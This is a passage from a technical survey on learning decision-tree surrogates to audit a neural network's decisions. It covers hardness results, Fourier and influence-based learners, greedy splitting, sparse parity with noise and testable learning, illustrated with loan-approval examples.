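2. Compare this hypothesis with the network on a fresh sample from D. If they agree on the whole sample, stop.
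3. If the network refuses an application that the hypothesis approves, make it a new reference application with an empty list.
4. If the network approves an application that the hypothesis refuses, take each list that does not cover it. Move the application toward that list's reference application, one feature at a time, for as long as the network still approves. Add the resulting rule to the list.
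5. From now on, approve an application if every list contains a rule that covers it. Return to step 2.

*Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (Feldman and Shoham, 2022) explains why this is fast for small trees. The number of queries is polynomial in n and in the sizes of two descriptions of the network, a list of ways to be approved and a list of ways to be refused. A tree provides both, because each leaf is one such way. Two reference applications never reach the same refusing leaf, and each reference application gets at most one rule per approving leaf, so a tree with three leaves of each kind produces at most nine rules. Each rule takes at most 5,050 queries for 100 features, because a change that failed once may succeed after others and the auditor has to try it again. That makes about 45,000 queries at worst. She also needs at most 13 samples of about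 560 applications each to be 95% confident that the final error is below 1%.

*On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions* (Bshouty, 2025) extends the theory to features with many ordered values, such as income, for networks that combine a limited number of monotone rules.

The output is a set of lists, not a tree, and it can be long. A tree with 1,024 leaves, half of them approving, could produce 512 lists of 512 rules. The method also depends heavily on the promise. Step 4 moves real applications through intermediate ones that nobody would submit. If the network behaves erratically there, the auditor collects rules about that behavior, and nothing limits their number. (Without the promise, as Vardi proved, queries no longer escape his bound.)

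*Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) shows that when the promise does hold, queries alone, without any examples, are enough to learn a tree of depth d exactly. The number of queries grows exponentially with d but only logarithmically with n, so a shallow tree needs relatively few queries even when n is large. The remaining difficulty is computing a small tree from the answers.

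### A network built from a graph

In 1993, Bshouty asked whether a fast algorithm could find the smallest tree by using queries. The question stayed open until *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proved that the problem is NP-hard. Only one earlier NP-hardness proof, by Vitaly Feldman in 2006, covered learners that can make queries, and it concerned lists of rules.

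The set-cover proofs do not carry over to learning with queries. In the translator example, the network approved any application that contained a 1, and the three-leaf tree matched it only on D. If the tree has to match everywhere, the network must follow the rule "approve if Ana's or Ben's feature is 1". An auditor could then find the cover by querying the four applications with a single 1. The reduction also fails, because anyone using a tree learner to solve set cover would have to answer the learner's queries, which requires already knowing the smallest cover.

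Koch and colleagues avoided this by starting from *vertex cover*, another NP-hard problem, in which the goal is to choose the fewest points of a graph that include at least one end of every line. They defined the network from the lines alone, as a function called IsEdge. It has one feature per point and outputs 1 if exactly two features are 1 and a line joins the corresponding points.

For example, suppose four people, A, B, C and D, can guarantee a loan, and the network approves it exactly when two of them sign and those two form one of the accepted pairs AB, AC, BC and CD. The people are the points and the accepted pairs are the lines. A and C form a smallest vertex cover, as do B and C, because every accepted pair includes at least one of the two and no single person belongs to all four pairs.

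This cover gives a tree:

- Did C sign? If so, ask about C's possible partners A, B and D in turn until one of them has signed.
- If C did not sign, did A? If so, the only possible partner left is B.
- If neither signed, refuse.
- Once two partners have signed, ask about anyone not yet mentioned, and approve if nobody else signed.

The tree has ten questions: two about the cover, four about partners (one for each accepted pair) and four to confirm that nobody else signed.

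Conversely, any correct tree contains a cover, for the same reason as in the translator example. The path on which every answer is "no" must include a question about at least one member of each accepted pair, or the tree would wrongly refuse that pair. The tree also needs a further question for each accepted pair. For instance, where the path includes a question about C, the "yes" branch must include one about D, or the tree could not distinguish C and D signing together from C signing alone. With q lines and a smallest cover of k points, every correct tree therefore has at least k + q questions, which is six here.

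The gap between six and ten is a problem for the proof, because the confirming questions can hide the difference between a small cover and a large one. The cover A, B and D, which has one person too many, also gives a tree with ten questions if D comes first. Koch and colleagues solved this by adding ℓ copies of every feature, as if each guarantor also had ℓ further pages to sign. The network now approves if the original signatures form an accepted pair and those two people have signed all their pages. It ignores everyone else's pages. Questions about the cover and about partners multiply by ℓ + 1, while the confirming questions stay as they were. For a graph with p points, the smallest tree has

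- at most (ℓ + 1)(k + q) + pq questions, and
- at least (ℓ + 1)(k + q) questions.

With 100 extra pages, the cover A and C gives a tree with at most 622 questions, while any tree whose all-"no" path runs through A, B and D has at least 707 questions. If ℓ is large enough, the size of the smallest tree therefore determines the size of the smallest cover.

For some small constant δ, it is NP-hard even to distinguish graphs that have a cover of k points from graphs in which every cover has at least (1 + δ)k points. This holds even if each point has only a few lines. The proof needs this restriction because q would otherwise be so much larger than k that the difference would be negligible compared with the total.

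### Hardness distillation

So far the tree has had to be right on every input, but an auditor only wants high fidelity on D. A much smaller tree might achieve that while making a few mistakes that rarely matter. Koch and colleagues closed this gap with a technique they call *hardness distillation*, which identifies a small set of inputs, a *coreset*, such that any tree that is right on all of them must be large.

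For the four guarantors, the coreset has nine applications: four signed by an accepted pair, four signed by one person each, and one that nobody signed. Nobody has to confirm anything on these nine, because none has more than two signatures and every pair is accepted. The cover A and C now gives a tree with six questions, the fewest that can get all nine applications right, and the cover A, B and D gives one with seven.

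The general construction combines two groups of inputs. One group forces any accurate tree to contain a long path, and the other forces the branches off that path to contain many questions. In this example, the unsigned application and the accepted pairs force the path to contain a cover, while the pairs and the single signatures force the branches to contain the questions about partners. With 100 extra pages per person, the coreset has 813 of the 2^404 possible inputs.

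Queries don't help the learner in this construction. Someone who has the list of accepted pairs can compute the network's answer to any query without knowing the smallest cover. She can therefore run a fast tree learner, answer its queries, draw its random examples from the coreset, and read the size of the smallest cover from the tree it returns. The problem stays NP-hard even when the learner receives a complete description of D and the network written as a larger decision tree. It also stays hard if the learner only has to decide whether a tree of the given size exists.

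If D is uniform over the 813 inputs, the argument applies only to trees with an error below 1/813. A tree that refuses everyone is wrong on only four of them. Koch and colleagues therefore gave half the weight to the unsigned application, a quarter to the accepted pairs and a quarter to pairs with one signature missing. A tree with a small constant error can then miss a few pairs, so the people on its all-"no" path cover most pairs instead of all. Adding both members of each missed pair completes the cover, and in graphs with few lines per point this adds little to its size. Finding a nearly accurate tree is therefore also NP-hard. The permitted error is below 1/64 even for graphs with only three lines per point, so the result applies only to trees with fidelity above 98.4%.

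None of these NP-hardness results depends on ETH. The paper also used ETH to derive a lower bound of roughly 2^√n on the running time. That bound has had no proof since ETH was refuted in October 2026, although SH would imply nearly the same bound.

### Any constant factor

The 2023 proof rules out only fast algorithms that find trees at most slightly larger than the smallest. It could not exclude a fast algorithm whose trees are at most twice as large, because a simple method for vertex cover already finds a cover with at most twice as many points as necessary. The method picks any uncovered line, adds both its ends to the cover, and repeats until every line is covered.

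*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning*, by the same three researchers, extends the result to every constant factor. It combines r independent copies of the network with an exclusive-or. In the example, the bank would bundle r loan files, and the new network would approve the bundle if an odd number of the files deserved approval. A tree can work through the files one after another, which multiplies together the numbers of leaves needed for each file. A tree with six questions has seven leaves, so the tree for two files has 49. Petr Savický had proved that no tree for such a combination has fewer leaves, and the paper extends his result to trees that only have to be right on a given set of inputs. A 1% gap between two sizes thus becomes a factor of 1.01^r, which reaches 2 at r = 70.

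The difficult part is to show the same for trees that make some mistakes. Earlier statements of this kind, called *XOR lemmas*, lost a constant factor in the exponent. Suppose the two sizes to distinguish are 100 and 110 leaves. If the lemma guarantees only 110^(0.9r) leaves instead of 110^r, the bound grows by a factor of about 69 per copy, which is less than 100, so it no longer distinguishes the two sizes.

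The new lemma avoids the loss by repairing the inaccurate tree. The repair adds to each leaf the questions still needed to settle every approved input that arrives there. The repaired tree makes no mistakes, so it must have the full size. For the guarantor network, the number of added questions is at most proportional to the error, because each unasked question that matters also causes mistakes on D. The inaccurate tree must therefore have been almost full size before the repair. For a single copy with 100 extra pages, a tree with 99% fidelity on the hard distribution still has at least 590 leaves, while a perfect tree has at least 606.

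The permitted error shrinks quickly as the factor grows. With r copies, the proof requires an error below 2^(−3r). If one copy gave a gap of 1%, a factor of 2 would take 70 copies, and the bound would apply only to trees that err on fewer than one input in 10^63, which is too small an error for any auditor to measure. Neither paper rules out a fast algorithm for an auditor who would accept 95% fidelity and a tree twice the smallest size.

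### The exhaustive method

The best known algorithm for finding the smallest tree is a dynamic program that takes 2^O(n) steps. It extends the caching idea of the optimal-tree solvers to trees of any depth. In a partly answered application, each feature is 0, 1 or still open, which makes 3^n combinations. For each combination, the program computes the smallest number of leaves L:

L = 1 if all remaining examples have the same label;

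L = the minimum, over all open features i, of L with xᵢ = 0 plus L with xᵢ = 1 otherwise.

If the search starts with the combinations that have the fewest open features, it takes about n·3^n steps for n features. At a billion steps a second, 20 features take 70 seconds, 30 take 71 days and 40 take 15,000 years.

The smallest tree that matches the network everywhere never tests an irrelevant feature, because replacing that test with either of its branches would give a smaller tree that still matches. By querying the network, the auditor can find the relevant features one at a time with the halving method, then run the program on those alone. The loan network has four relevant features out of 100, so the program needs about 324 steps.

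More generally, a tree with s leaves has s − 1 questions, so it has at most s − 1 relevant features. If a tree with 21 leaves matches the network exactly, it uses at most 20 features. The auditor can query every combination of their values, about a million at most, and find the smallest tree in about a minute. For a tree with 15 questions, TREPAN's limit, this would take a fraction of a second. In the realizable case, NP-hardness therefore becomes a practical obstacle only for trees that are already tedious to read.

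The trees in these hardness proofs are also deep, because their all-"no" path must contain a whole vertex cover, whose size grows in proportion to the number of points. The proofs therefore do not apply to an auditor who fixes a depth of 3 or 4 and searches every tree of that depth.

### Trees polynomially larger than the smallest

An auditor might accept a tree with s² leaves when s would be enough. No known result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm with queries that achieves this for every distribution, but nobody has found one. Taking more copies in the exclusive-or construction cannot settle the question. The logarithms of the gap and of the tree's size both grow in proportion to the number of copies r, so for a given graph the gap remains the same tiny power of the size. If SAT has no randomized quasipolynomial algorithm, the method rules out factors of 2^((log s)^γ) for any γ < 1,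 but these grow more slowly than any fixed power of s.

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's method, which does not use queries, is still the fastest known among those that may return a tree larger than the smallest one. Koch conjectures that queries cannot improve its exponent, meaning that no algorithm that can query the network would find an accurate tree in n^o(log s) steps, however large the tree. The set-cover conjecture implies such a bound for random examples, but there is no comparable evidence yet for queries. Even a fast algorithm would be of limited use for reading a network, since it could return a tree with 2,500 leaves when one with 50 would suffice.

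## Faster learning when inputs are uniformly random

The hardness results for learning trees all depend on an artificial distribution D, such as one that produces only applications built from accepted pairs of guarantors. But when D is the *uniform distribution*, in which every feature is an independent fair coin flip, an auditor who can also query the network can learn agnostically, without any guarantee that a small tree fits the network. One method takes polynomial time but returns something other than a tree, and another returns a tree in slightly more than polynomial time. Both methods measure fidelity on uniformly random applications, which few real applications resemble.

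### The Fourier expansion of a tree

Suppose a network uses three features. If the applicant has a job (x₁), it approves those with low debt (x₂). Otherwise it approves those with a guarantor (x₃). Write "yes" and "approve" as +1, and "no" and "refuse" as −1. The decision is then

f = ½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃.

If the applicant has a job, x₁ is 1, the x₃ terms cancel, and f equals x₂. Otherwise, the x₂ terms cancel and f equals x₃.

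Every function of yes-or-no features equals a weighted sum of this kind, called its *Fourier expansion*. Each term is a product of some of the features, multiplied by a weight called its *coefficient*. In the new notation, the product is an exclusive-or, because it is −1 when an odd number of its factors are −1. The coefficient is the share of uniform inputs on which the product matches the decision, minus the share on which it does not. For example, x₁x₂ matches f on six of the eight inputs, so its coefficient is 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1.

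A small tree has a small total weight, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The leaf for applicants with a job and low debt corresponds to the expression ¼(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂), which is 1 for applicants who reach that leaf and 0 for everyone else. It expands to four terms with coefficient ¼, so its total weight is 1. A leaf at depth w gives 2^w terms with coefficients ±2^(−w), so its total weight is also 1. The tree is the sum of these expressions, each with a plus or minus sign for its leaf's answer, so a tree with s leaves has total weight at most s. The example tree has four leaves and a total weight of 2.

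### Finding the large coefficients

Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour used this fact in 1993 to learn trees in polynomial time with queries. The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* show why a few large coefficients are enough. The learner keeps only coefficients of size at least ε/s. Since the total weight is at most s, there are at most s²/ε of them. The squares of the others add up to at most ε/s times s, which is ε. The learner predicts "approve" when the sum of the kept terms is positive. Wherever this prediction is wrong, the sum differs from f by at least 1, so the prediction is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. For s = 8 and ε = 0.05, the learner needs at most 1,280 of the 2^100 products.

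The learner can't test 2^100 products one by one, so it sorts them into groups:

1. Divide the products into those that contain x₁ and those that do not.
2. Estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each group, and discard any group whose sum is below the square of the smallest coefficient worth finding.
3. Divide each remaining group by whether its products contain x₂, then x₃, and so on, discarding groups in the same way.

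If the smallest coefficient worth finding is θ, at most 1/θ² groups remain after each round, because the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. After n rounds, each remaining group is a single product.

The auditor needs queries for step 2. To estimate the sum for the group of products that contain x₁ but not x₂, she fills in the other 98 features at random, draws two independent settings of x₁ and x₂, and runs the network on both resulting applications. She multiplies together the two decisions and the two values of x₁, then averages the result over many repetitions. With random examples alone, she would practically never see two applications that agree on those 98 features.

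A polynomial-time algorithm can still need many queries. According to *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, a deterministic algorithm needs about 2^(18d)·log n queries to learn a depth-d tree exactly. At depth 3, that is about 1.8 × 10^16·log n queries. A randomized algorithm by Feldman needs only about 2^(2d)·log n, but both algorithms assume that such a tree fits the function being learned.

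### Learning without the promise

Without that promise, the network's own coefficients may have an enormous total weight, and the argument for keeping only the large ones fails. *Agnostically Learning Decision Trees* (Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans, 2008) gives an algorithm for arbitrary networks that returns a function almost as accurate on uniform inputs as the best tree with s leaves.

The algorithm searches all weighted sums of products with total weight at most s for one that is close to the network on average. The best tree is one of these sums, so the closest sum is at least as close to the network as the best tree. The average of two such sums also has total weight at most s, so the search can improve its current sum in small steps without getting stuck at a worse one than the optimum. Each step uses the large coefficients of the disagreement between the current sum and the network, which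 Kushilevitz and Mansour's method finds. Finally, the learner picks a threshold and approves every application for which the sum exceeds it. At least one threshold between −1 and 1 gives an error of at most opt + ε.

This takes time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε, whereas no known agnostic learner runs in polynomial time for every distribution. *Learning and smoothed analysis* (Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng, 2009) removes the need for queries when the features are independent and their probabilities are randomly shifted by small amounts. But the output is a threshold on a sum of perhaps thousands of exclusive-ors, which is too complex for an auditor to read.

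### Influence

To get a tree, an algorithm has to decide which questions to ask. The *influence* of a feature is the probability that flipping it changes the network's decision on a uniformly random input. (Some papers redraw the feature at random instead, which halves the number.)

The loan tree from the beginning tests missed payments, debt, time in the job and home ownership. Flipping "missed a payment" changes the decision for applicants with high debt if they own a home, and for those with low debt if they have less than two years in the job. Each condition holds half the time, so the influence is ½. Debt also has influence ½. Time in the job matters only to applicants with a missed payment and low debt, who are a quarter of the total, so its influence is ¼. Home ownership also has influence ¼, and the other 96 features have influence 0.

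These influences add up to 1.5. For any decision tree, the sum is at most the average number of features the tree tests, because flipping a feature that the tree doesn't test on a given input doesn't change the output. This average is 2.5 for the loan tree and at most log₂ s for any tree with s leaves on uniform inputs. A small tree therefore has few influential features, however large n is.

### An algorithm that returns a tree

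*Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, the 2021 paper by Blanc and colleagues, uses influence to shorten the exhaustive search. Its *pruning lemma* shows that the search can ignore questions with little influence. For example, if the two subtrees below a question give different answers on only 2% of the inputs that reach it, replacing the question with one of those subtrees causes errors on 1% of those inputs. Removing every question with influence below τ in this way causes a total error of at most τ/2 times the average number of questions per input, which is at most (τ/2)·log₂ s. In the tree that remains, every question has influence at least τ among the inputs that reach it.

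The algorithm looks for the best tree of this kind:

1. Estimate the influence of every feature by running the network on random inputs and on copies with that feature flipped.
2. Keep the features with influence at least τ as candidates for the root.
3. For each candidate, and for each way to divide the s leaves between its two sides, find the best subtrees by the same method, with the root's answer held fixed.
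4. Return the combination with the smallest error, and cache the results.

The search stops at depth log₂(s/ε). A leaf below that depth receives at most a share ε/s of uniform inputs, so cutting off all such leaves adds at most ε to the error. This depth limit alone allows an exhaustive search in about n^(log(s/ε)) steps. The candidate list makes the search faster because its length depends on s and ε but not on n.

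In the agnostic case, a network may follow a small tree on 90% of inputs and behave erratically on the rest, which can make a large share of all n features influential. Blanc and colleagues therefore *smooth* the network, replacing its decision on each input with its average decision on nearby inputs, which are generated by redrawing each feature with a small probability. Smoothing changes a small tree little, because redrawing seldom affects the few features on an input's path. It also averages out the erratic behavior, which again limits the number of influential features.

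The algorithm returns a tree with at most s leaves and error at most opt + ε, in time

Õ(n²)·(s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. For a fixed ε this is poly(n)·s^O(log log s). The dependence on ε is less favorable, because ε also appears in the exponent. If s = n and ε is 0.01, the time is n^O(log log n), but if ε shrinks to 1/n it is n^O(log n), no better than older methods.

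The bounds help little at the sizes most auditors work with. For a depth-3 tree in the realizable case, allowing 10% error from pruning limits the list to 45 candidates. With a million features, the search then considers about 91,000 sequences of three questions instead of 10^18, although it must estimate a million influences at each step. With 100 features, it still considers about one eleventh as many sequences as the exhaustive search. In the agnostic case, the proof limits the list only to millions of candidates, so it excludes none of 100 features. The exhaustive search finds the best depth-3 tree for uniform inputs in 200 seconds and needs no flipped copies.

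Monotone networks are easier because a feature's influence equals its coefficient in the Fourier expansion, which the auditor can estimate from random examples. The squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² features can have influence τ or more. In the same example, this leaves at most 225 candidates, even without a promise.

For other networks, replacing queries with random examples would require a breakthrough. Blanc and colleagues point out that an algorithm that did this in poly(n) steps times any function of s would learn k-juntas in polynomial time for some growing k, a famous open problem even for uniform inputs. There is also no known polynomial-time algorithm that returns a tree, even given the network's full description. *Reconstructing Decision Trees* (2020) offers a more efficient alternative for an auditor who needs a surrogate's answers on only a few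 inputs. For trees of polynomial size, its algorithm computes each answer with a number of queries polynomial in log n, and all the answers are consistent with a single tree close to the network.

### Why greedy splitting often works and sometimes fails

Influence also helps explain CART and C4.5. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) analyzes a greedy method that always splits on the most influential feature. Unlike CART, this method succeeds on the network that approves applicants with a home or a guarantor but not both, because those two features have influence 1 and all others have influence 0.

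If some tree with s leaves fits perfectly, this greedy method reaches error ε with at most s^O(log(s/ε)·log(1/ε)) leaves, but it can build far larger trees than necessary. One example is a network that first checks two features, x₁ and x₂. If either is 1, a third feature, y, determines the output. If both are 0, the network repeats the procedure with three new features, for up to h rounds. One last feature determines the output for any cases that remain.

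The best tree tests x₁ and x₂ first. But flipping y changes the output on three-quarters of all inputs, so y has influence ¾, while x₁ and x₂ have influence ¼ each. The greedy method therefore tests y first and then has to test x₁, x₂ and the variables of all later rounds in both branches, so each round doubles the size of the tree. For h = 10, the best tree has 42 leaves and the greedy tree has 6,140.

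Most of those leaves handle rare inputs, so an auditor who accepted some error could prune them. Blanc and colleagues ruled this out with a more elaborate construction that replaces y with an exclusive-or of k features. The greedy method queries all k features first, which produces 2^k copies of the rest of the tree. Even at constant error, it needs roughly s^(log s) leaves. For monotone networks, the first feature CART queries is also the most influential one, and a weaker but still superpolynomial lower bound applies to CART, C4.5 and every similar program.

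Such failures might disappear when the features' probabilities are not exactly 50%. For example, if 60% of applicants own a home and 60% have a guarantor, the network with the "but not both" rule approves 40% of homeowners and 60% of the others, a difference CART can detect. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach proved that small random shifts in the probabilities make greedy splitting work for k-juntas, and they conjectured the same for all trees of depth k.

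Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting*, refuted the conjecture. Their counterexample starts from a network in which a three-digit code selects one of eight criteria, and the selected criterion determines the network's decision. A tree of depth 4 can represent this network by splitting on the three digits and then on the selected criterion. Each criterion slightly predicts the decision by itself, but a single digit of the code does not, so greedy algorithms split on the criteria first. With k digits there are 2^k criteria. To keep the digits uninformative when the features are drawn with biased coins, the construction replaces each digit with the exclusive-or of several features. Greedy trees then need depth 2^Ω(k), exponential in k, to be accurate. A variant shows that the result for k-juntas also fails if the network differs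 from a k-junta on a few inputs, as an audit has to expect.

On the positive side, Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, extended the guarantee for influence-based splitting to every *product distribution*, in which the features are independent but can have any probabilities. If a tree of depth D that asks Δ questions on average fits the network exactly, the greedy tree has at most

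max((e·Δ/(ε·D))^(ΔD), e^(ΔD))

leaves, where e is 2.718. The proof assigns each leaf a cost, equal to the probability of reaching it times the total influence of all features there. The tree's error is at most the sum of these costs. Each split lowers the sum by the influence of the chosen feature times the probability of reaching that leaf. An inequality by O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio guarantees that while the decisions at a leaf are still mixed, some feature there has substantial influence, so the cost keeps falling.

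For a complete tree of depth 3 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows 8 trillion leaves. The true maximum is 128, because such a tree uses at most seven features and the greedy method never splits on a feature without influence. The theorem is informative only for larger trees. It also assumes the realizable case and yes-or-no features, and it does not cover the pruning that CART applies afterwards.

### Coin flips and real applicants

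None of these guarantees transfers automatically to the applicants a bank sees. Suppose the bank's network approves an applicant if debt is below 40% of income and none of ten warning flags, such as a bankruptcy or a fraud marker, is present. Among real applicants, 90% have no flag and 80% have low debt, independently of the flags. On coin-flip applications, each flag is present half the time, and only one application in 1,024 has none. Compare two surrogates:

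| Surrogate | Fidelity on coin-flip applications | Fidelity on real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 99.95% | 28% |
| Approve if debt is below 40% of income | 50.05% | 92% |

With ε = 0.01, a learner for uniform inputs may return the first surrogate but must reject the second. Every feature has an influence of at most 0.1%, so a search over influential features would find no candidates and return a single leaf.

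The auditor can discover the problem by measuring the tree's fidelity on real applicants, but guarantee (b) covers only coin-flip applications. It would extend to real ones if no application were much more likely in reality than under coin flips, because the tree's error rate can grow by at most the largest ratio between those two probabilities. With 100 features and a million equally likely real applications, that ratio is about 10^24, which is too large for the extended guarantee to be useful.

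Text is even further from uniform. If the features record which of 50,000 words occur in a message, a message drawn uniformly at random contains about 25,000 different words.

Product distributions would solve the problem with the warning flags, since the auditor could give every feature its real frequency, but they cannot represent features that depend on one another. Suppose 50 features record which of 50 equally common regions an applicant lives in. If the auditor sets each feature to 1 independently with probability 2%, only 37% of the generated applicants live in exactly one region. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2023) concede in *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* that such correlations have limited the practical relevance of learners for uniform inputs.

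Their remedy is to split the population into groups within which the features are close to independent. For instance, features might be independent among employees and among the self-employed, but not in the two groups combined. The 2023 method needed samples from groups it chose. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement. It proved that random examples are not enough to discover the right groups, but a learner can succeed without knowing them. The learner tries every way to split the population with a tree of depth d, runs the simple learner on each group, and keeps the combination that is most accurate on a separate test sample. This takes n^O(d) time and tolerates noise if the simple learner does.

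Depth d now measures the complexity of the population, not of the network. If employment status is the only source of dependence, d is 1. The 50 region features alone would require a depth of 49, unless the auditor encoded the region more compactly. She also cannot easily check that a given d is enough, although *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) describes a tree learner for uniform inputs that can return no answer when its assumption fails.

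## Certifying that no shallow tree does much better

For any input distribution, exhaustive search can guarantee (b), that no tree of the same depth does much better than the auditor's, in about m·n^d steps. The learners for uniform inputs are much faster, but their guarantee holds only when the features of each application are independent fair coin flips.

An agnostic learner can supply the guarantee even if its output is not a tree. Suppose its error is guaranteed to be at most opt + 0.01, where opt is the lowest error of any tree of depth d, and its hypothesis has an error of 8%. Every tree of depth d then has an error of at least 7%, so an auditor whose own tree has an error of 9% knows that no other tree of that depth is more than two percentage points better. If the hypothesis is far more accurate than any such tree, this bound is too low to be useful. The speed of such a learner depends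 largely on how fast one problem about hidden exclusive-ors can be solved.

### Sparse parity with noise

Suppose a network takes 1,000 features, each 0 or 1, and approves an application when an odd number of five particular features are 1, except that it does the opposite on a random 10% of applications. An auditor has the network's decisions on random applications, where each feature is a coin flip, and wants to find the five features. This is an example of *sparse parity with noise*, in which the labels follow the parity (exclusive-or) of k hidden features out of n, and each label is wrong with some probability η below one half.

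There are about 8 trillion subsets of five features out of 1,000. The right subset agrees with 90% of the labels, and every other subset agrees with half of them, even if it has four of the five features right, so the auditor can't tell when she is close. By the union bound, about 410 examples are enough to identify the right subset with 95% confidence. But checking every subset against 410 examples takes 3.4 × 10^15 steps, or 39 days at a billion steps a second.

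The noise makes this problem hard, as it does in learning with errors. Without it, elimination would find the five features from about 1,000 examples in about a second. With 10% noise, the chance that 1,000 examples are all correct is less than one in 10^45.

A parity of d features depends only on those features, so a tree of depth d can compute it. An agnostic learner for depth-5 trees with ε = 0.1 must therefore return a hypothesis with an error of at most about 20% on the auditor's examples. If the labels were coin flips, every hypothesis would have an error of 50%, so the auditor can tell from the learner's error whether a hidden parity exists. To find the parity's features, the auditor can scramble one feature at a time across all examples and run the learner again. The learner fails to reach this low error only when the scrambled feature belongs to the parity.

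A procedure that could confirm, whenever this is true, that no depth-5 tree has a fidelity above 0.6 would solve the problem even without producing a tree. It would confirm this for coin-flip labels but not for labels from a hidden parity, which some depth-5 tree matches with fidelity 0.9.

### Faster than trying every subset

The fastest known algorithms split the hidden set in half. Suppose it has four features. The auditor makes a list with one row for each pair of features, containing the exclusive-or of that pair on every example. She then makes a second list by taking the exclusive-or of each entry with the example's label. However the hidden set is split into two pairs, the row for one pair in the first list agrees with the row for the other pair in the second list on 90% of the examples, while unrelated rows agree on about half.

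Finding one correlated pair among N random rows is called the *light bulb problem*. For sparse parity, N is about n^(k/2), so comparing all pairs takes about N² = n^k steps, which is no faster than exhaustive search. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018) solves the problem in about N^(2ω/3) steps, where ω is the exponent for multiplying two matrices. *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (2023) gives ω < 2.37286, so the time is about N^1.58, or n^(0.79k).

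For four features out of 1,000, with all constants set to 1, that means about 1 billion steps instead of checking 41 billion subsets. Strassen's method, which programmers often use in practice, has ω ≈ 2.81 and would need 48 billion steps, so the saving at this size is only theoretical.

*Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) notes that the earlier algorithms, by Grigorescu and colleagues (2011), Gregory Valiant (2015) and Karppa and colleagues (2018), all need at least as many steps as there are subsets of k/2 features, at any noise rate. It adds a simpler method, which uses little memory, for low noise. In April 2026, *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) still cited Valiant's algorithm and the low-noise method for this problem. (It also distinguishes the problem from "sparse LPN", in which each example contains few 1s, rather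 than the hidden set being small.)

Better algorithms have so far reduced only the constant in front of k in the exponent. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm runs in time n^o(k), even with unlimited examples. Researchers conjecture that none exists, even for the easier task of distinguishing a hidden parity from random labels. This conjecture is separate from ETH, so the refutation of ETH does not affect it.

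If the conjecture is true, an auditor with random examples cannot get guarantee (b) in time n^o(d), even for uniform inputs. Exhaustive search is then optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent, but running times can still differ greatly within that factor. For 1,000 features and depth 5, the exhaustive search needs about 1.2 million examples and takes 38,000 years, compared with 39 days for the parity search. Most of the difference comes from the number of examples, because measuring every tree to within a percentage point takes far more of them than telling 90% from 50%.

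### Feldman's theorem

Queries make the parity problem easy. Flipping one of the five hidden features changes the network's decision 82% of the time, while flipping any other feature changes it 18% of the time. About 50 random applications per feature are enough to tell the difference, so 100,000 queries replace the 39-day search. *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* (Karchmer, 2023) describes the same contrast for parities on any number of features. With queries and uniform inputs, an agnostic learner runs in polynomial time, whereas the known methods that use only random examples take slightly less than exponential time.

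In 2009, Vitaly Feldman proved that this advantage disappears if the learner has to work for every distribution. If an algorithm can agnostically learn a class with queries in this setting, another can do so from random examples alone, with at most a polynomial increase in running time.

A short argument shows why. Suppose such a learner runs in time t. An auditor who has only a file of M labeled applications can run it anyway:

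1. She treats the file as the whole population, so that each application on it has probability 1/M.
2. When the learner asks for a random example, she picks one from the file.
3. When it queries an application on the file, she looks up the decision. For any other application, she answers "refuse".

These answers are consistent with a network that refuses everyone not on the file. An agnostic learner must work for every network and every distribution, so its hypothesis must be near the best on the file. The learner has time to write a hypothesis of at most about t bits. If M is at least about t·ln 2/(2ε²), the union bound over all hypotheses of that length shows that its error under D is within ε of its error on the file. The auditor therefore gets a hypothesis that is near the best for the real applicants too, without querying the network.

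For a learner that takes a million steps, with ε = 0.01, the file would need about 3.5 billion applications. Queries can therefore still greatly reduce the data and time a real auditor needs, but by no more than a polynomial factor.

The argument fails in the realizable case, because no small tree would fit the invented refusals. It also fails for learners that only have to handle uniformly distributed inputs, because the applications on file are not spread uniformly over all possible applications. Karchmer concludes that if his query learners could handle arbitrary distributions, they would no longer need queries.

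We can also infer from Feldman's theorem that Vardi's lattice-based bound extends to agnostic learners with queries. If such a learner were fast for every distribution, Feldman's theorem would turn it into a fast learner without queries, which Vardi's assumptions exclude. Under those assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm with queries can agnostically learn trees with up to n leaves for every distribution, whatever form its output takes. The same holds for an auditor who would accept a list of short rules instead of a tree, since Vardi extends his bound to such lists.

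If the sparse parity conjecture holds, the same argument gives a more precise bound: a distribution-free agnostic learner for trees of depth d needs time n^Ω(d), even with queries. Cryptographers have studied the lattice assumption more widely than this conjecture, but it gives a bound only for depths that grow with n.

### Learners that may refuse to answer

An auditor cannot avoid these bounds by checking that the inputs are uniform and then using a fast learner for uniform inputs, because the check is infeasible. Bun and colleagues cite a result that testing whether a distribution on n yes-or-no features is uniform takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, about 10^15 for 100 features.

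Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed a more modest goal in 2023, called *testable learning*. A testable learner may refuse to answer, but it must meet two conditions with high probability:

- *Soundness*: if it returns a hypothesis, the error is at most opt + ε on the actual distribution D, whatever D is.
- *Completeness*: if D is uniform, it returns a hypothesis.

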